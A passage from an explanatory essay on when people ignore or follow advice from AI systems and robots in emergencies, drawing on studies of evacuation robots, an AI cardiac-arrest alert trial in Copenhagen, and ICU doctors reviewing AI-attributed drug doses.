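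In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) warns that laboratory results may not predict what people do in real emergencies, when they are often tense and confused. No experiment could safely reproduce the fear of a real fire, and the treasurer's ten-minute limit creates a different kind of pressure.

### Ignoring good advice in an emergency

Distrust can be just as dangerous. If the treasurer releases the payment because her colleague has made her suspicious, it costs £71,540 on average, compared with £540 for holding it until tomorrow.

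*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) measured what happened when people could ignore an AI's warnings in real emergencies. In 2018 and 2019, an AI monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. When it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher an alert.

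The AI recognised 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers. Yet its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition. Among confirmed arrests that the AI had detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent with an alert and 90.5 per cent without one. In 22 cases, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

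Only 17.8 per cent of the AI's alerts were correct, so a dispatcher would usually have been justified in thinking an alert was wrong. But it could still have made sense to send a full emergency response. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest, so obeying the alerts would have been worthwhile if missing an arrest was more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. This seems likely, although recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives, and an unnecessary trip can delay help for somebody else.

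People also ignore warnings from simpler systems. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often stay in a building after a fire alarm sounds. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, according to Wagner, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot that persuaded them to leave could have been valuable, even if it sometimes chose a poor route. But *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a shift in research towards robots that only keep out of people's way, partly because people might follow a faulty guide into danger. This design avoids that risk, but it also means the robots can't guide people out of a fire.

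Too little trust can be more common than too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI. They missed 3.9 per cent of the opportunities for help, while the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had been right. The quizzes were not emergencies, and the better balance between trust and doubt depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

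Even experts can accept unsafe advice and reject safe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors prescribed drugs for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They then saw doses that the researchers had written but attributed to an AI. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones. They had no time pressure, so they might do worse on a busy ward.

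A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. If only one in 20 were, doctors who behaved the same way would reject about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones out of every 1,000. Rejecting that many safe recommendations might be acceptable if an unsafe dose could kill and rejecting a safe one delayed treatment by only a few minutes, but not if the patient needed the drug immediately.

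The doctors could also ask a senior colleague for help. They asked for it in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any recommendation, and in 57 per cent after they saw an unsafe one. In total, they stopped or referred 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations. Junior doctors asked for help 70 per cent of the time and senior doctors 28 per cent, so an AI adviser may be safer for beginners if somebody more experienced is available to help.
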